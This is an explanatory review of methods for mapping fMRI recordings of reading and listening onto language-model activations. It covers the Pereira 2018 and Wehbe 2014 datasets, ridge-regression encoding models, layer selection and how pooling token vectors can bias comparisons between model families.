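# Using brain recordings to probe neural-network language models: encoding and decoding methods and their pitfalls

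## Brain scans, language models and the two directions of mapping

Brain-to-model mapping is a family of methods for comparing the human brain with neural networks that process language. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text. They run the same text through a language model, a network trained to predict missing or upcoming words, and save the intermediate numbers it computes. They then fit a statistical mapping between the recordings and those numbers, and test it on text not used in the fitting. An encoding model predicts the recordings from the language model's numbers, and a decoding model predicts the numbers from the recordings.

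Most of these studies record with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity to within a few millimetres but blurs it over seconds. Abdou (2022), in *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*, describes the alternatives. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by active neurons and tracks the timing of their activity much more closely. Electrocorticography (ECoG) is precise in both space and time, but its electrodes sit on the surface of the brain, so researchers can collect data only from patients who need the procedure for clinical reasons.

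### What the scanner measures

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. When neurons become more active they use more oxygen, and nearby blood vessels supply more than they need. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. The extra blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which distorts the magnetic field around it, so the image brightens slightly at that spot. This change in brightness is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

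The scanner records one brightness value per image for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. In the reading experiments in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018), a voxel measured 2 mm on each side after processing, and about 50,000 voxels covered one person's grey matter. The scanner took a new image every 2 seconds, an interval called the repetition time, or TR.

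The BOLD signal is slow because it depends on blood flow. After a burst of neural activity, it takes 4 to 6 seconds to peak and about another 10 to settle, a rise and fall called the haemodynamic response. Fluent readers take in three or four words a second, so by the time the response to one word peaks, they are a dozen or more words further on, and the responses to all those words overlap in the signal.

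The signal is also faint, with a typical change of 0.6–0.8% of the baseline brightness according to Koc and colleagues. Small head movements, the heartbeat and breathing also change the brightness. Breathing does so by altering the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the whole brain. Researchers compensate by showing the same text several times or by scanning a few people for many hours.

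Researchers have not settled how faithfully blood oxygen follows neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption separately from the BOLD signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption moved the opposite way. The experiment did not include reading for comprehension, and the finding is a bigger problem for interpretation than for prediction. Regression weights can be negative, so a mapping can still predict a voxel whose BOLD signal moves opposite to its oxygen consumption. But the finding casts doubt on the inference that a voxel with a rising signal was more active.

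### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. A model of the GPT type uses the last layer's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights to improve those probabilities.

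Much of the work on reading data uses GPT2-XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is far smaller than the models of 2026. Each of its 48 layers computes a vector of 1,600 numbers for every token, so a twelve-token sentence yields 921,600 numbers. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, whereas models such as Google's BERT also use later tokens.

Older methods produce static embeddings, in which each word has a single vector. In GloVe, the best known of these methods in this field, the vector has 300 numbers and is computed from counts of which words occur near which others in a very large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A whole sentence is usually represented by the average of its content words' vectors, which discards word order, so "the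 nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse" get the same vector. A transformer's activations are contextual representations, so the vector for "bank" changes with the surrounding words, and the two sentences get different representations.

### The language network

Reading a sentence engages vision, attention and effort as well as language, so many studies predict only the voxels that respond specifically to language. To find them, researchers run a localizer, a short separate scan that contrasts two conditions. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. In some blocks, participants read sentences such as "THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED WAS TOO LONG FOR THE MEETING", one word at a time. In others, they read pronounceable nonsense of the same length, such as "LAS TUPING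 CUSARISTS FICK". Both conditions involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences involve retrieving the meanings of words and combining them. Researchers then search five broad areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes, and their mirror images on the right, and define the person's language network as the 10% of voxels there whose response to sentences most exceeds their response to nonwords.

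Language voxels have to be located separately in each person because their exact positions differ between people, and averaging across brains would mix one person's language voxels with unrelated neighbouring voxels in another. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports that the locations within one person are highly consistent across six versions of the localizer.

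The boundaries of the language network are less settled. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, scanned 772 people and found 17 further areas, including some in the hippocampus and cerebellum, that respond to both written and spoken language. Most of these areas respond selectively to language, and the extended network still takes up less than 5% of the grey matter. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, object to the emphasis on regions because, in their view, language depends on interactions across widespread networks and on the white-matter pathways that join them. Encoding models that treat each voxel separately leave out those interactions, and a study confined to the language network cannot detect a match between model and brain anywhere else.

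### One sentence, from the screen to a score

In Pereira and colleagues' second experiment, participants in a brain scanner read passages on topics such as the clarinet. Each sentence appeared on a screen for 4 seconds, with a 4-second gap before the next. Each participant read each passage three times.

The scanner takes four images in those 8 seconds, but none of them isolates the response to the clarinet sentence, because that response is delayed and overlaps with the responses to neighbouring sentences. A preliminary statistical model separates them. It assumes that every sentence triggers a haemodynamic response of a standard shape, and it estimates how large each response must have been in each voxel to produce the recorded signal. This gives one number per voxel for the clarinet sentence. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) takes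 the same approach, estimating one value per voxel for each reading of a sentence and averaging over three readings.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, gave GPT2-XL the passage from its first word to the end of the sentence in question, so that the activations could reflect what came earlier, as a reader's understanding does. The model produces a vector for every token, but the scan has only one value per voxel for the whole sentence, so the researchers reduced the token vectors to one by taking the last, the average or the sum. At each layer, the clarinet sentence is then represented by 1,600 numbers.

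For each voxel, a linear regression finds 1,600 weights, one per activation, that bring the weighted sum of each sentence's activations close to the value the scanner recorded, across all the training sentences. The second experiment has 384 sentences, far fewer than the number of weights, so an unrestrained regression can fit its training data exactly without finding a relationship that holds for new sentences. Ridge regression, the usual choice, reduces this overfitting by penalising large weights.

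The main safeguard against overfitting is to test the regression on passages withheld from fitting. Suppose the researchers withheld the clarinet sentence and the rest of its passage. They would then use the weights fitted on the other passages to predict each voxel's response from the language model's activations for that sentence. A voxel's encoding score is the correlation between its predicted and recorded values across all the withheld sentences. Hadidi and colleagues did this for 12,155 language-network voxels pooled from nine people, fitting a separate regression for each voxel at each layer.

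A continuous story requires one change to the regression, because there is no gap between the responses to successive sentences. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes a regression that includes several copies of each feature, each shifted by a different delay. The weights on these copies are fitted separately for each voxel, so voxels can differ in the timing of their responses.

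### Encoding, decoding and the linear mapping

Pereira and colleagues themselves mapped in the other direction, from brain to text. Their decoder took 5,000 voxels from one person's brain image and predicted a 300-dimensional GloVe vector, using a separate regression for each dimension. They fitted it on brain images for 180 single words and then applied it to images for whole sentences. They compared each predicted vector with the vectors of candidate sentences to see how near the correct one was.

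Encoding and decoding use much the same data and algebra but answer different questions. An encoding model scores each voxel separately, so it shows where in the brain the features help and how much of the signal they leave unexplained. A decoder pools its voxels and shows whether the features can be recovered from the image at all. It can do well using a small part of the image while most of the activity remains unexplained. In *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023) therefore treat decoding as a test of whether information is present, and accept that an encoding model may serve as a model of the process that produces the response. Dupré la Tour and colleagues claim less for encoding, concluding only that a voxel represents some of the information in the features that predict it.

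The main argument for keeping the mapping linear is that it makes it easier to tell how much of a successful prediction comes from the language model. Abdou calls linearity a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how two kinds of measurement relate. Given enough data, a flexible nonlinear mapping could work out a good deal of grammar and meaning from something as crude as a list of the words in a sentence. If it predicted brain activity well, nobody could tell how much of the success came from the language model. A linear mapping can stretch, combine or ignore activations, but it can build very little that was not already there. When it succeeds, the relevant information must already be in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can reach. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) calls such information "linearly accessible".

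Linear mappings also have practical advantages. A few hundred sentences are too little data to fit a much more flexible mapping, and a linear model's weights are easy to interpret because a large weight marks a feature that strongly affects the predicted signal. But if a linear mapping fails, the information may still be in the model in some other form. Linearity is also not a very strict standard of resemblance, because a regression with 1,600 weights per voxel can use a small part of the activations and ignore the rest.

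### Two aims for one regression

Researchers fit these mappings for two purposes, often in the same study. To explain the brain, they take a candidate description of the text from the language model, hold it fixed, and compare voxels to see which regions respond to which kind of information. To probe the model, they hold the voxels fixed and compare layers, architectures or training methods to see which activations come closest to a human response. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe work of the second kind that also tries to improve models. In 2019, for instance, Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, continuing its training so that it would predict fMRI recordings.

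Each purpose relies on knowledge that is still incomplete. If the twentieth layer of GPT2-XL predicts activity in a patch of frontal cortex, that explains little about the cortex until we know what the layer represents. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* argues that the activations predict well because they capture many aspects of language at once, so a good score does not reveal which aspect produced the prediction. An AI researcher can learn about the layer from the same score only to the extent that neuroscientists know what that patch of cortex does.

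### From nouns to transformers

This line of work goes back to Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*. They described each of 60 nouns by how often it occurs near each of 25 verbs of sensing and acting in a huge collection of text. A weighted sum of these 25 numbers predicted the activity of each voxel. To test the model, they withheld two nouns, predicted the brain image for each, and checked whether the predictions matched the right recordings. Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading*, studied connected text by having participants read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Using a model built on 195 features of each word, from its visual form to its role in the story, they could identify which of two story segments a person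 was reading with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers had chosen or counted those features. In 2018 Jain and Huth instead used a recurrent language model, which processes a text word by word and carries a running summary forward. Its activations predicted brain responses to spoken stories better than static embeddings did. Transformers entered this work in 2019, when Toneva and Wehbe compared layers and context lengths in four language models on the Harry Potter recordings. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on three datasets.

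That 2021 study is the source of the claim now in dispute. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, meaning all the variation not due to noise. They also found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its activations predicted brain recordings. From this they concluded, as quoted by Hadidi and colleagues, that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms" of the brain. They proposed that a brain understanding a sentence and a network trained to predict the next word perform some of the same computations. The results could also support the weaker conclusion that brains and language models end up holding some of the same information about a text.

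## The Pereira 2018 and Wehbe 2014 reading datasets

The 100% figure that Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 comes from brain images that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. Many studies of language models have reused those images and the Harry Potter recordings that Wehbe and colleagues published in 2014, but neither team collected its data for that purpose. Pereira's group wanted a decoder that could recover the meaning of a text on any topic from a scan. Wehbe's group wanted to find out which parts of the brain handle which parts of reading, from word length to characters' emotions. Each design suited its original aim, but some of its features have made comparisons with language models difficult.

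### Choosing 180 words to cover a vocabulary

A decoder that works on any topic would ideally be trained on scans of a whole basic vocabulary, about 30,000 words, but scanning that many would take too long. The signal is faint and slow, so each word must appear several times and well apart from the next, which limits a session to a few hundred stimuli at most. Pereira and colleagues therefore looked for a small set of words that would cover the whole range of meanings.

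Pereira et al. (2018) took GloVe vectors for 29,805 words, computed how similar every pair was, and grouped the words by spectral clustering. This method describes each word by a list of numbers, here 100, that summarises its similarities to all the other words. Two words end up close together when they resemble the same words and differ from the same words. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorted these descriptions into 200 clusters. When the researchers ran k-means directly on the GloVe vectors, many of the clusters made no obvious sense. They used 200 clusters because that was the most one scanning session could hold with up to six repetitions of each stimulus.

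Most of the 200 clusters were easy to name, such as dwellings, body parts, virtues and manners of speaking. The researchers dropped 20 that were not, which held either rare and unrelated words or very common and uninformative ones. From each of the other 180 they picked one word by hand, either the natural name of the cluster or a typical member. The list had 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 23 adjectives, 6 adverbs and one function word. To check its coverage, they counted how many of the 180 words had an extreme value, meaning one in the top 10% of the vocabulary, on each of GloVe's 300 dimensions. Every dimension had at least five such words, and the median was 16. So the list covers meaning as GloVe describes it, but the check does not test whether it also covers the distinctions that matter most to the brain.

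In experiment 1, 16 people saw these words in the scanner. A word on its own is often ambiguous, so the researchers showed each one in three ways: in bold within a short sentence, beside a picture, and at the centre of a "word cloud" of five other words from its cluster. Each display lasted 3 seconds, with a 2-second gap. Participants saw every word four to six times in each format, with a new sentence or picture each time but always the same cloud. For the main analyses, the researchers averaged the brain images from the three formats. This should keep what the formats have in common, which is hopefully the word's meaning, and average out the effects of the photographs and typography.

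### 627 sentences in 168 passages

Later work on language models draws mostly on experiments 2 and 3, where participants read sentences. Some papers call these "EXP1" and "EXP2", so "EXP1" can be mistaken for the experiment on single words. Experiment 2 has 384 sentences in 96 passages of four sentences each. The passages resemble short encyclopedia entries and cover 24 broad topics, with four passages per topic. The four on musical instruments, for example, describe the clarinet, the accordion, the piano and the violin.

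Experiment 3 has 243 sentences in 72 passages of three or four sentences, on 24 unrelated topics such as skiing, dreams and bone fractures. A third of the passages are first- or third-person narratives. The agency that funded the project supplied the texts, and Pereira and colleagues ran the experiment only after handing over their finished decoder, so they could not have adjusted the decoder to suit the texts.

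Participants saw each sentence whole for 4 seconds and read it at their own speed, with an extra 4 seconds of rest after each passage. They did the three readings in separate scanning sessions, with the passages in a new random order each time. Based on the published run lengths, this took about three hours of scanning per person in experiment 2 and two hours in experiment 3. At the reported average sentence lengths (11.8 and 13.15 words), the two experiments together contain only about 7,700 words.

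The Pereira 2018 dataset has one brain image per sentence, which is an estimate of the response to that sentence and assumes the standard haemodynamic shape. The scanner ran continuously, and Pereira and colleagues discarded only the first 10 seconds of each run. Some later descriptions of the image are misleading. *Query Augmentation by Decoding Semantics from Brain Signals* (2024) equates each sentence with one TR, or a single scan. A draft of the critique by Hadidi and colleagues gave a similar account, which puzzled the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who asked in *Open reviews* (2025) whether Pereira's team had thrown away every other image.

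With the paper, the team released only these estimates and their labels, and promised the underlying scans for later. Anyone who starts from the estimates also accepts the assumption about the shape of the response. They cannot let the timing of the response vary from voxel to voxel, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend for stories, because the estimates do not include the time course.

### Which people, and which version of the scans

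Papers that use the Pereira 2018 dataset do not all include the same participants. In the original paper, eight of the 16 participants went on to experiment 2 and six to experiment 3. Later papers usually report nine participants in experiment 2 and six in experiment 3, for a total of ten people, five of whom did both.

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) explain the change in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They dropped one participant scanned at Princeton so that all the data came from one scanner. They also restored two people whom Pereira and colleagues had left out of experiment 2 because of their decoding results in experiment 1. These changes raise the number of participants in experiment 2 from eight to nine. For experiment 3, the numbers add up only if it began with seven participants. The original paper gives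 seven at one point but six everywhere else.

Pereira and colleagues used the results of experiment 1 to decide whom to scan again, so their sample leans towards people whose brain images are easy to decode. That was sensible for building a decoder, but it is less suitable for measuring how well a language model matches a typical reader. Kauf and colleagues therefore describe their choice to restore the two participants as the conservative one.

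Kauf and colleagues also processed the scans differently. They blurred each voxel slightly with its neighbours, a step the original paper does not list. They filtered out only signal drifts with periods longer than 200 seconds, rather than the original 100, so more slow drift remains. This drift makes images taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, which matters when researchers choose test sentences. Kauf and colleagues also kept only voxels in the language network, 13,553 across the ten people, whereas the original decoder used 5,000 voxels selected from all of the grey matter.

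Smaller discrepancies are harmless but can waste a reader's time. Kauf and colleagues count 12,195 language voxels in experiment 2, while Hadidi and colleagues count 12,155. *Query Augmentation by Decoding Semantics from Brain Signals* reports 177 passages, although the two experiments' 96 and 72 passages add up to 168.

### One chapter at two words a second

Wehbe and colleagues scanned nine people but discarded one person's data because of artefacts they could not remove. The other eight read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which appeared one word at a time in the centre of the screen, with each word shown for half a second. The chapter took about 45 minutes, split into four runs with short breaks. The scanner took an image every 2 seconds, or once every four words.

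Participants read two words a second, which is slower than the three or four of ordinary reading. They could not look back if they lost track of the text, and every word stayed on the screen for the same time, whether it was "of" or "broomstick". They had practised with a video beforehand and found the pace comfortable.

All the participants already knew the story from the books or the films, and the researchers reminded them of the events leading up to chapter 9, so they could follow the text despite starting mid-novel. But they often knew what was coming, which complicates any claim about how the brain predicts the next word. Language models trained on large amounts of web text may well have had the chapter in their training data too.

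### The 195 features and the 74% result

To model the recordings, Wehbe and colleagues described every word of the chapter with 195 numbers. Some encoded simple properties, such as the number of letters. Others encoded the word's part of speech, grammatical role and position in the sentence. A third group represented its meaning, using counts of which words occur together in large collections of text. The rest represented the story: which character the text was about, whether that character was moving, acting or feeling something, and whether someone was speaking. They left out the location of the action because it hardly changed during the chapter.

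They added up the features of the four words in each 2-second interval and fitted a linear model for every voxel of every reader. For a single voxel, the predicted signal at image *t* is

y(t) = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ · fⱼ(t − k)

where fⱼ is the value of feature *j*, *k* runs over the four preceding images, and the weights wⱼₖ come from ridge regression. That makes 195 × 4 = 780 weights per voxel, for a recording of roughly 1,300 images. The researchers also tried five and six preceding images, and no region improved significantly.

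Wehbe et al. (2014) fitted their model on nine-tenths of the chapter, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different tenths held out. They divided the held-out text into passages spanning 20 brain images, which is 40 seconds of reading or about 80 words. For each passage, the model predicted the brain activity for the true text and for another passage picked at random. The prediction for the true passage was closer to the real recording, by Euclidean distance, 74% of the time.

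Wehbe and colleagues calculated this accuracy by joining the recordings of all eight readers end to end and classifying 40 seconds of text at a time, so it does not apply to one person or a single word. Toneva and Wehbe (2019) point out in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* that accuracy would be close to chance with a single fMRI image. Wehbe and colleagues put little emphasis on the exact value. They thought the new finding was that fMRI, despite being slow, could follow reading at close to normal speed.

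Wehbe et al. then ran the same test with one type of feature at a time, on small cubes of brain tissue. The test succeeded with word length in the visual cortex, as expected. It succeeded with grammatical features across the temporal lobes on both sides, including a large area on the right that they had not expected. It also detected dialogue near the right temporo-parietal junction, a region that other studies link to reasoning about what people think.

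The 2014 maps warrant some caution. The features correlate with one another (for example, passages of dialogue also have their own grammar and vocabulary), and the analysis did not separate their effects. The boundaries of the regions also moved considerably when the researchers left out a smoothing step, and they wrote of "the fickleness of brain imaging results".

Hand-built features are easier to interpret than a language model's activations. If the dialogue feature predicts activity in a region, we know what the feature represents. Toneva and Wehbe replaced the 195 features with language-model activations and reversed the purpose of the dataset, using what neuroscientists knew about the regions to interpret the activations.

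### Why the number of images varies

The sample size of the Harry Potter data is variously given as 5,176 words, 43 minutes or 1,294 images. Each word of the chapter takes half a second, for a total of 2,588 seconds, and there is one image every two seconds.

Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, report 1,351 images, which is 57 more. At 2 seconds each, 1,351 images take about 45 minutes, the session length that Wehbe and colleagues reported. The extra two minutes or so are most likely the parts of the four runs when no story was on the screen.

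Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, report 1,211 images. This is 140 fewer than 1,351, or 35 fewer for each of the four runs, which suggests that the runs were trimmed at their ends. Trimming is common. *BrainLLM* (2023), for instance, describes a set of story recordings that omits the first and last five images of every story because the signal is unreliable there. Since 1,211 images are too few to cover the chapter's 5,176 words, the trimming would also have removed at least 83 images of reading, or more than 300 words.

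The three counts are all correct, but they are not interchangeable, and each overstates the dataset's effective size. Neighbouring images share most of their haemodynamic response, so 1,211 images carry far less information than the same number of independent measurements would. The whole chapter amounts to about 65 of the 20-image passages used in the original test.

### What each design makes possible

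Repetition is the main strength of the Pereira data, and the gaps between sentences help to separate one response from the next. Toneva and Wehbe note that most experiments of this kind test their predictions on a part of the material that participants saw several times. The Harry Potter data has no repeated part and no separate test set, so they scored 20 images at a time to make up for it. (Accuracy had levelled off at around 15 in the 2014 study.)

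Aw and colleagues got a correlation of 0.36 for GPT2-XL on the Pereira data and 0.10 on the Harry Potter data. Noise probably accounts for much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers compressed the activations to ten numbers per word for the Harry Potter data, which may have lowered that score, and the choice of test items may have raised the Pereira score.

The Pereira data are useful for questions about meaning because their sentences are grouped by topic. Each sentence is closely related to others in its passage, less closely related to those in other passages on the same topic, and unrelated to those on other topics. Kauf and colleagues used this structure by giving GPT2-XL a more or less closely related sentence in place of the one the participant had read, then measuring how much less accurately the model predicted the brain responses. The Wehbe data don't allow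 this comparison because they come from a single chapter about one set of characters.

But the same structure puts four sentences about the clarinet in a row, so a regression can learn a lot about one of them from the others. The sentences are separated in time but related in content, so the common description of them as "isolated sentences" is only partly right.

The Harry Potter data is much better than the Pereira data for studying long context. A sentence in the Pereira data has at most three others before it, whereas a word late in a run of the Harry Potter chapter follows more than a thousand words, and the reader has to keep track of the characters and their quarrels. Toneva and Wehbe could therefore vary how many preceding words a language model received and see which brain regions responded to the longer stretches.

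The Pereira experiments show each sentence for 4 seconds, whether it has five words or 20, so the number of words per second varies fourfold, and that alone could drive part of the signal. The Harry Potter experiment presents its story at a constant rate, but the story is a single chapter by one author. A region that seems to track social conflict may instead be tracking something else that happens when Harry and Malfoy are in the same scene.

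### Larger story datasets, and why the small ones survive

Several public datasets now offer much more material. LeBel and colleagues (2023), from Alexander Huth's group in Texas, recorded eight volunteers as each listened to 27 stories from podcasts such as The Moth Radio Hour, and three of the eight heard many more. An earlier dataset, usually called Moth Radio Hour, has six people who both read and listened to the same 11 stories. In the reading version, each word stayed on the screen for as long as the speaker took to say it. Narratives pools recordings of many people who heard a few stories each, and the Little Prince corpus contains recordings of people listening to all of Saint-Exupéry's book.

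| Dataset | People | Scanning per person | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira 2018, experiment 2 | 8 (9 in later analyses) | about 3 hours | 384 sentences, read three times |
| Pereira 2018, experiment 3 | 6 | about 2 hours | 243 sentences, read three times |
| Wehbe 2014 | 8 | 45 minutes | one chapter, read once |
| Moth Radio Hour | 6 | about 2¼ hours reading, and the same listening | 11 stories |
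| LeBel 2023 | 8 | about 6 hours (far more for three people) | 27 stories, heard |
| Little Prince (English) | 49 | about 1½ hours | one audiobook, heard |
| Narratives | more than 300 | about an hour for those who heard at least four stories | short stories, heard |

Encoding models usually fit each brain separately, so hours of recording per person matter more than the number of people for accurate prediction. LeBel 2023 has far more data per person, with 9,244 brain images against 1,211. A large group like the one in Narratives is more useful for testing whether a result holds across the population.

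One stated reason for still using the small datasets is, oddly, their size. Aw and Toneva, in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022), chose the Harry Potter data for its rich story world and because it was one of the largest public datasets in samples per participant. Merlin and Toneva still gave the second reason in 2026, for the Harry Potter and Moth Radio Hour data together. That reason is hard to accept for the Harry Potter chapter when it is compared with LeBel 2023. It is easier to defend if the comparison is restricted to reading, since most of the large datasets are recordings of people listening, where the sound of the speech also drives brain activity.

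Convenience is surely one reason researchers keep using these datasets. Aw and colleagues scored their models on the Pereira data with Brain-Score, a public package containing the recordings and test procedure, and ran the Harry Potter analysis with open code based on Toneva and Wehbe's. Researchers can score a new model on both datasets within days and compare the results with years of earlier scores, though the new scores have the same flaws.

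Hadidi and colleagues had to use the Pereira data to check Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 result, because that result was about the Pereira data. Nastase accepts the correction but objects to drawing wide conclusions from it. He calls the datasets in the 2021 study "oddball", with few participants and rather impoverished texts, and argues that a finding that fails there may still hold in long, natural stories. He suggests looking at datasets such as LeBel 2023, Narratives and the Little Prince. By the same reasoning, a finding that holds on the Pereira sentences may not hold in natural stories.

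In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the Pereira data a smaller role, as a more controlled check on what they find in stories. They run the same comparison on three LeBel listeners, the 49 English listeners to the Little Prince and ten Pereira readers. They keep all the sentences of each passage together in either the training data or the test data.

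## Turning a model's activations into predictors of a scan

A regression on the Harry Potter recordings needs one row of numbers for each brain image, but a language model produces a separate vector for every token at every layer. Researchers therefore have to decide how much text to give the model, which layer to use, how to combine the tokens that fall within one image, how to allow for the slow blood response, and whether to compress the result. Some of these decisions change a study's conclusions.

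### How much preceding text

A transformer's vector for a word depends on the other text in the input. Longer inputs do not always improve predictions, even though the reader has read the whole story up to that word. Toneva and Wehbe fed each model only the most recent *k* words of the Harry Potter chapter and varied *k*. In the three models whose layers they compared, the deepest layers predicted brain activity better as *k* grew towards ten words and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL, which was designed for long inputs, kept improving.

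Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, used 20 words of context for three small GPT-2 models, after checking that more words brought no substantial gain. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used the whole current sentence, about 15 words on average, because a complete sentence resembles the text the models were trained on. Their main model was a version of BERT, which also uses later words, so a word's vector reflected parts of the sentence the listener had not yet heard. Toneva and Wehbe avoided this by ending the input at the current word.

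Researchers tend to give larger models hundreds of words of context. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, gave LLaMA2-7B between 256 and 512 preceding words. The number varies because they saved computation by moving a 512-word window forward 256 words at a time. One pass through the model then covers 256 new words, each with at least 256 words before it, whereas moving the window one word at a time requires a new pass for every word.

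The *LITcoder* software (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) offers both methods, along with a third that empties the window when it is full and starts again. This third method takes little compute, but the first words after each reset have almost no context, so their vectors change abruptly at points where nothing special happens in the story. Every method has this problem at the start of a story. Binhuraib and colleagues drop the first 50 images (100 seconds) of their main test story to avoid such artefacts.

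The context given to a model can also be wrong. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues describe such a mistake in the code repository for their 2021 study, *The neural architecture of language*. They gave the models all the sentences on a topic as context, in a fixed order, so a model processing the passage on the violin could also be using the passages on the clarinet, the accordion and the piano. But each participant read the passages in a different random order, so some had not yet read about the clarinet when they reached the violin.

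According to the repository's note, scores with the two kinds of context correlate very closely, so the error does not affect the published results. The correlation is good evidence for the ranking of the models but weaker evidence for the size of any one score, since two sets of scores can correlate closely even if one is higher throughout. Hadidi and colleagues corrected the error in their own analysis by using only the preceding sentences of the same passage.

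### Which layer, and on what data

GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and a study usually reports the score of just one. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a regression for every layer and kept the layer that scored best on the test data. Each score contains some noise, and the highest of the 48 is likely to be inflated by it. A model with more layers has more chances to get an inflated score, so the method favours deep models.

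Hadidi and colleagues kept this procedure so that their results would be comparable, but they took two precautions. They tried 48 values of the tunable setting in their simple comparison models, to match the number of layers in GPT2-XL. They also repeated the selection on validation data, a part of the training data set aside for such decisions, and got nearly identical results, so the bias was small in their case. Choosing on validation data is still safer because it keeps the test data out of the choice, and it takes little extra work.

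A simpler way to protect the test data is to choose the layer beforehand. Kolling and Toneva used layer 15 of the 32 in LLaMA2-7B because earlier studies had found intermediate layers among the most predictive. They acknowledge that they did not test how much their results depend on this choice. Merlin and Toneva used the last layer of their GPT-2 models, which is riskier because Toneva and Wehbe had found that middle layers predict best when the context is longer than 15 words.

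Other researchers choose a layer separately for each brain region. Yang and colleagues did this for 416 regions, then checked whether the choices were stable by drawing 5,000 random samples of their participants, with replacement, and counting how often each layer came out best in each region. This check matters because most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions. The "best" layer in such a region may have ranked first largely by chance, and a map of best layers can look orderly or disorderly for the same reason. The best layer also depends on how researchers divide the data. On the Pereira sentences, GPT2-XL's middle layers score highest only when whole passages are held out.

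### Combining tokens into one vector

Each sentence in the Pereira data has one brain response but a dozen or more token vectors. Researchers can keep the last token's vector, average all the vectors or add them up. Schrimpf and colleagues kept the last token's vector, which in these sentences is always that of the full stop.

Hadidi and colleagues tested how using the last token's activations, rather than their mean or sum across tokens, affects comparisons between two kinds of transformer. Left-to-right models, such as GPT2-XL, use only earlier tokens as context, while bidirectional ones, such as BERT, also use later tokens. The study compared ten left-to-right models with 28 bidirectional ones in all 280 pairings, holding out whole passages for testing. With the last token, the left-to-right model predicted brain responses significantly better in 51.1% of the pairs. With the mean, the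 sum, or whichever method suited each model best, it did so in fewer than 10%. Using the last token therefore accounted for most of the apparent advantage of left-to-right models, which Schrimpf and colleagues had taken as a sign that these models were uniquely brain-like.

This is probably because of how the two families are trained. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next token. After a full stop, that is the start of the next sentence, and predicting it well takes information about the whole passage so far. The full stop is also the only token in the sentence whose vector can draw on all the words. A bidirectional model learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so any of its vectors can draw on the whole sentence. Nothing in its training particularly favors collecting the meaning at the full stop, which is itself very easy to guess. The vector there may hold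 little besides punctuation, while the useful information is spread over the other tokens.

Using only the last token's vector does not work for static embeddings. GloVe has a single vector for the full stop, so every sentence that ends in one would get identical predictors, and the regression could not tell the sentences apart. Hadidi and colleagues therefore left static models out of the last-token comparison. The last token was also the worst of the three methods overall on the Pereira data, so it is a poor default even for a study that uses only left-to-right models.

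The choice between the mean and the sum is less clear. The argument for the sum is that each word triggers its own blood response and the responses roughly add up. But a sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so it also encodes the length of the sentence and, in the Pereira data, the reading speed. It can therefore score well for a reason that has little to do with the language model. The mean removes most of this information, including any part of it that matters to the brain. In the Harry Potter data the choice makes no difference, because every image covers exactly four words. The sum of the word vectors is always four times the mean, so the two give the same regression once the predictors are standardised.

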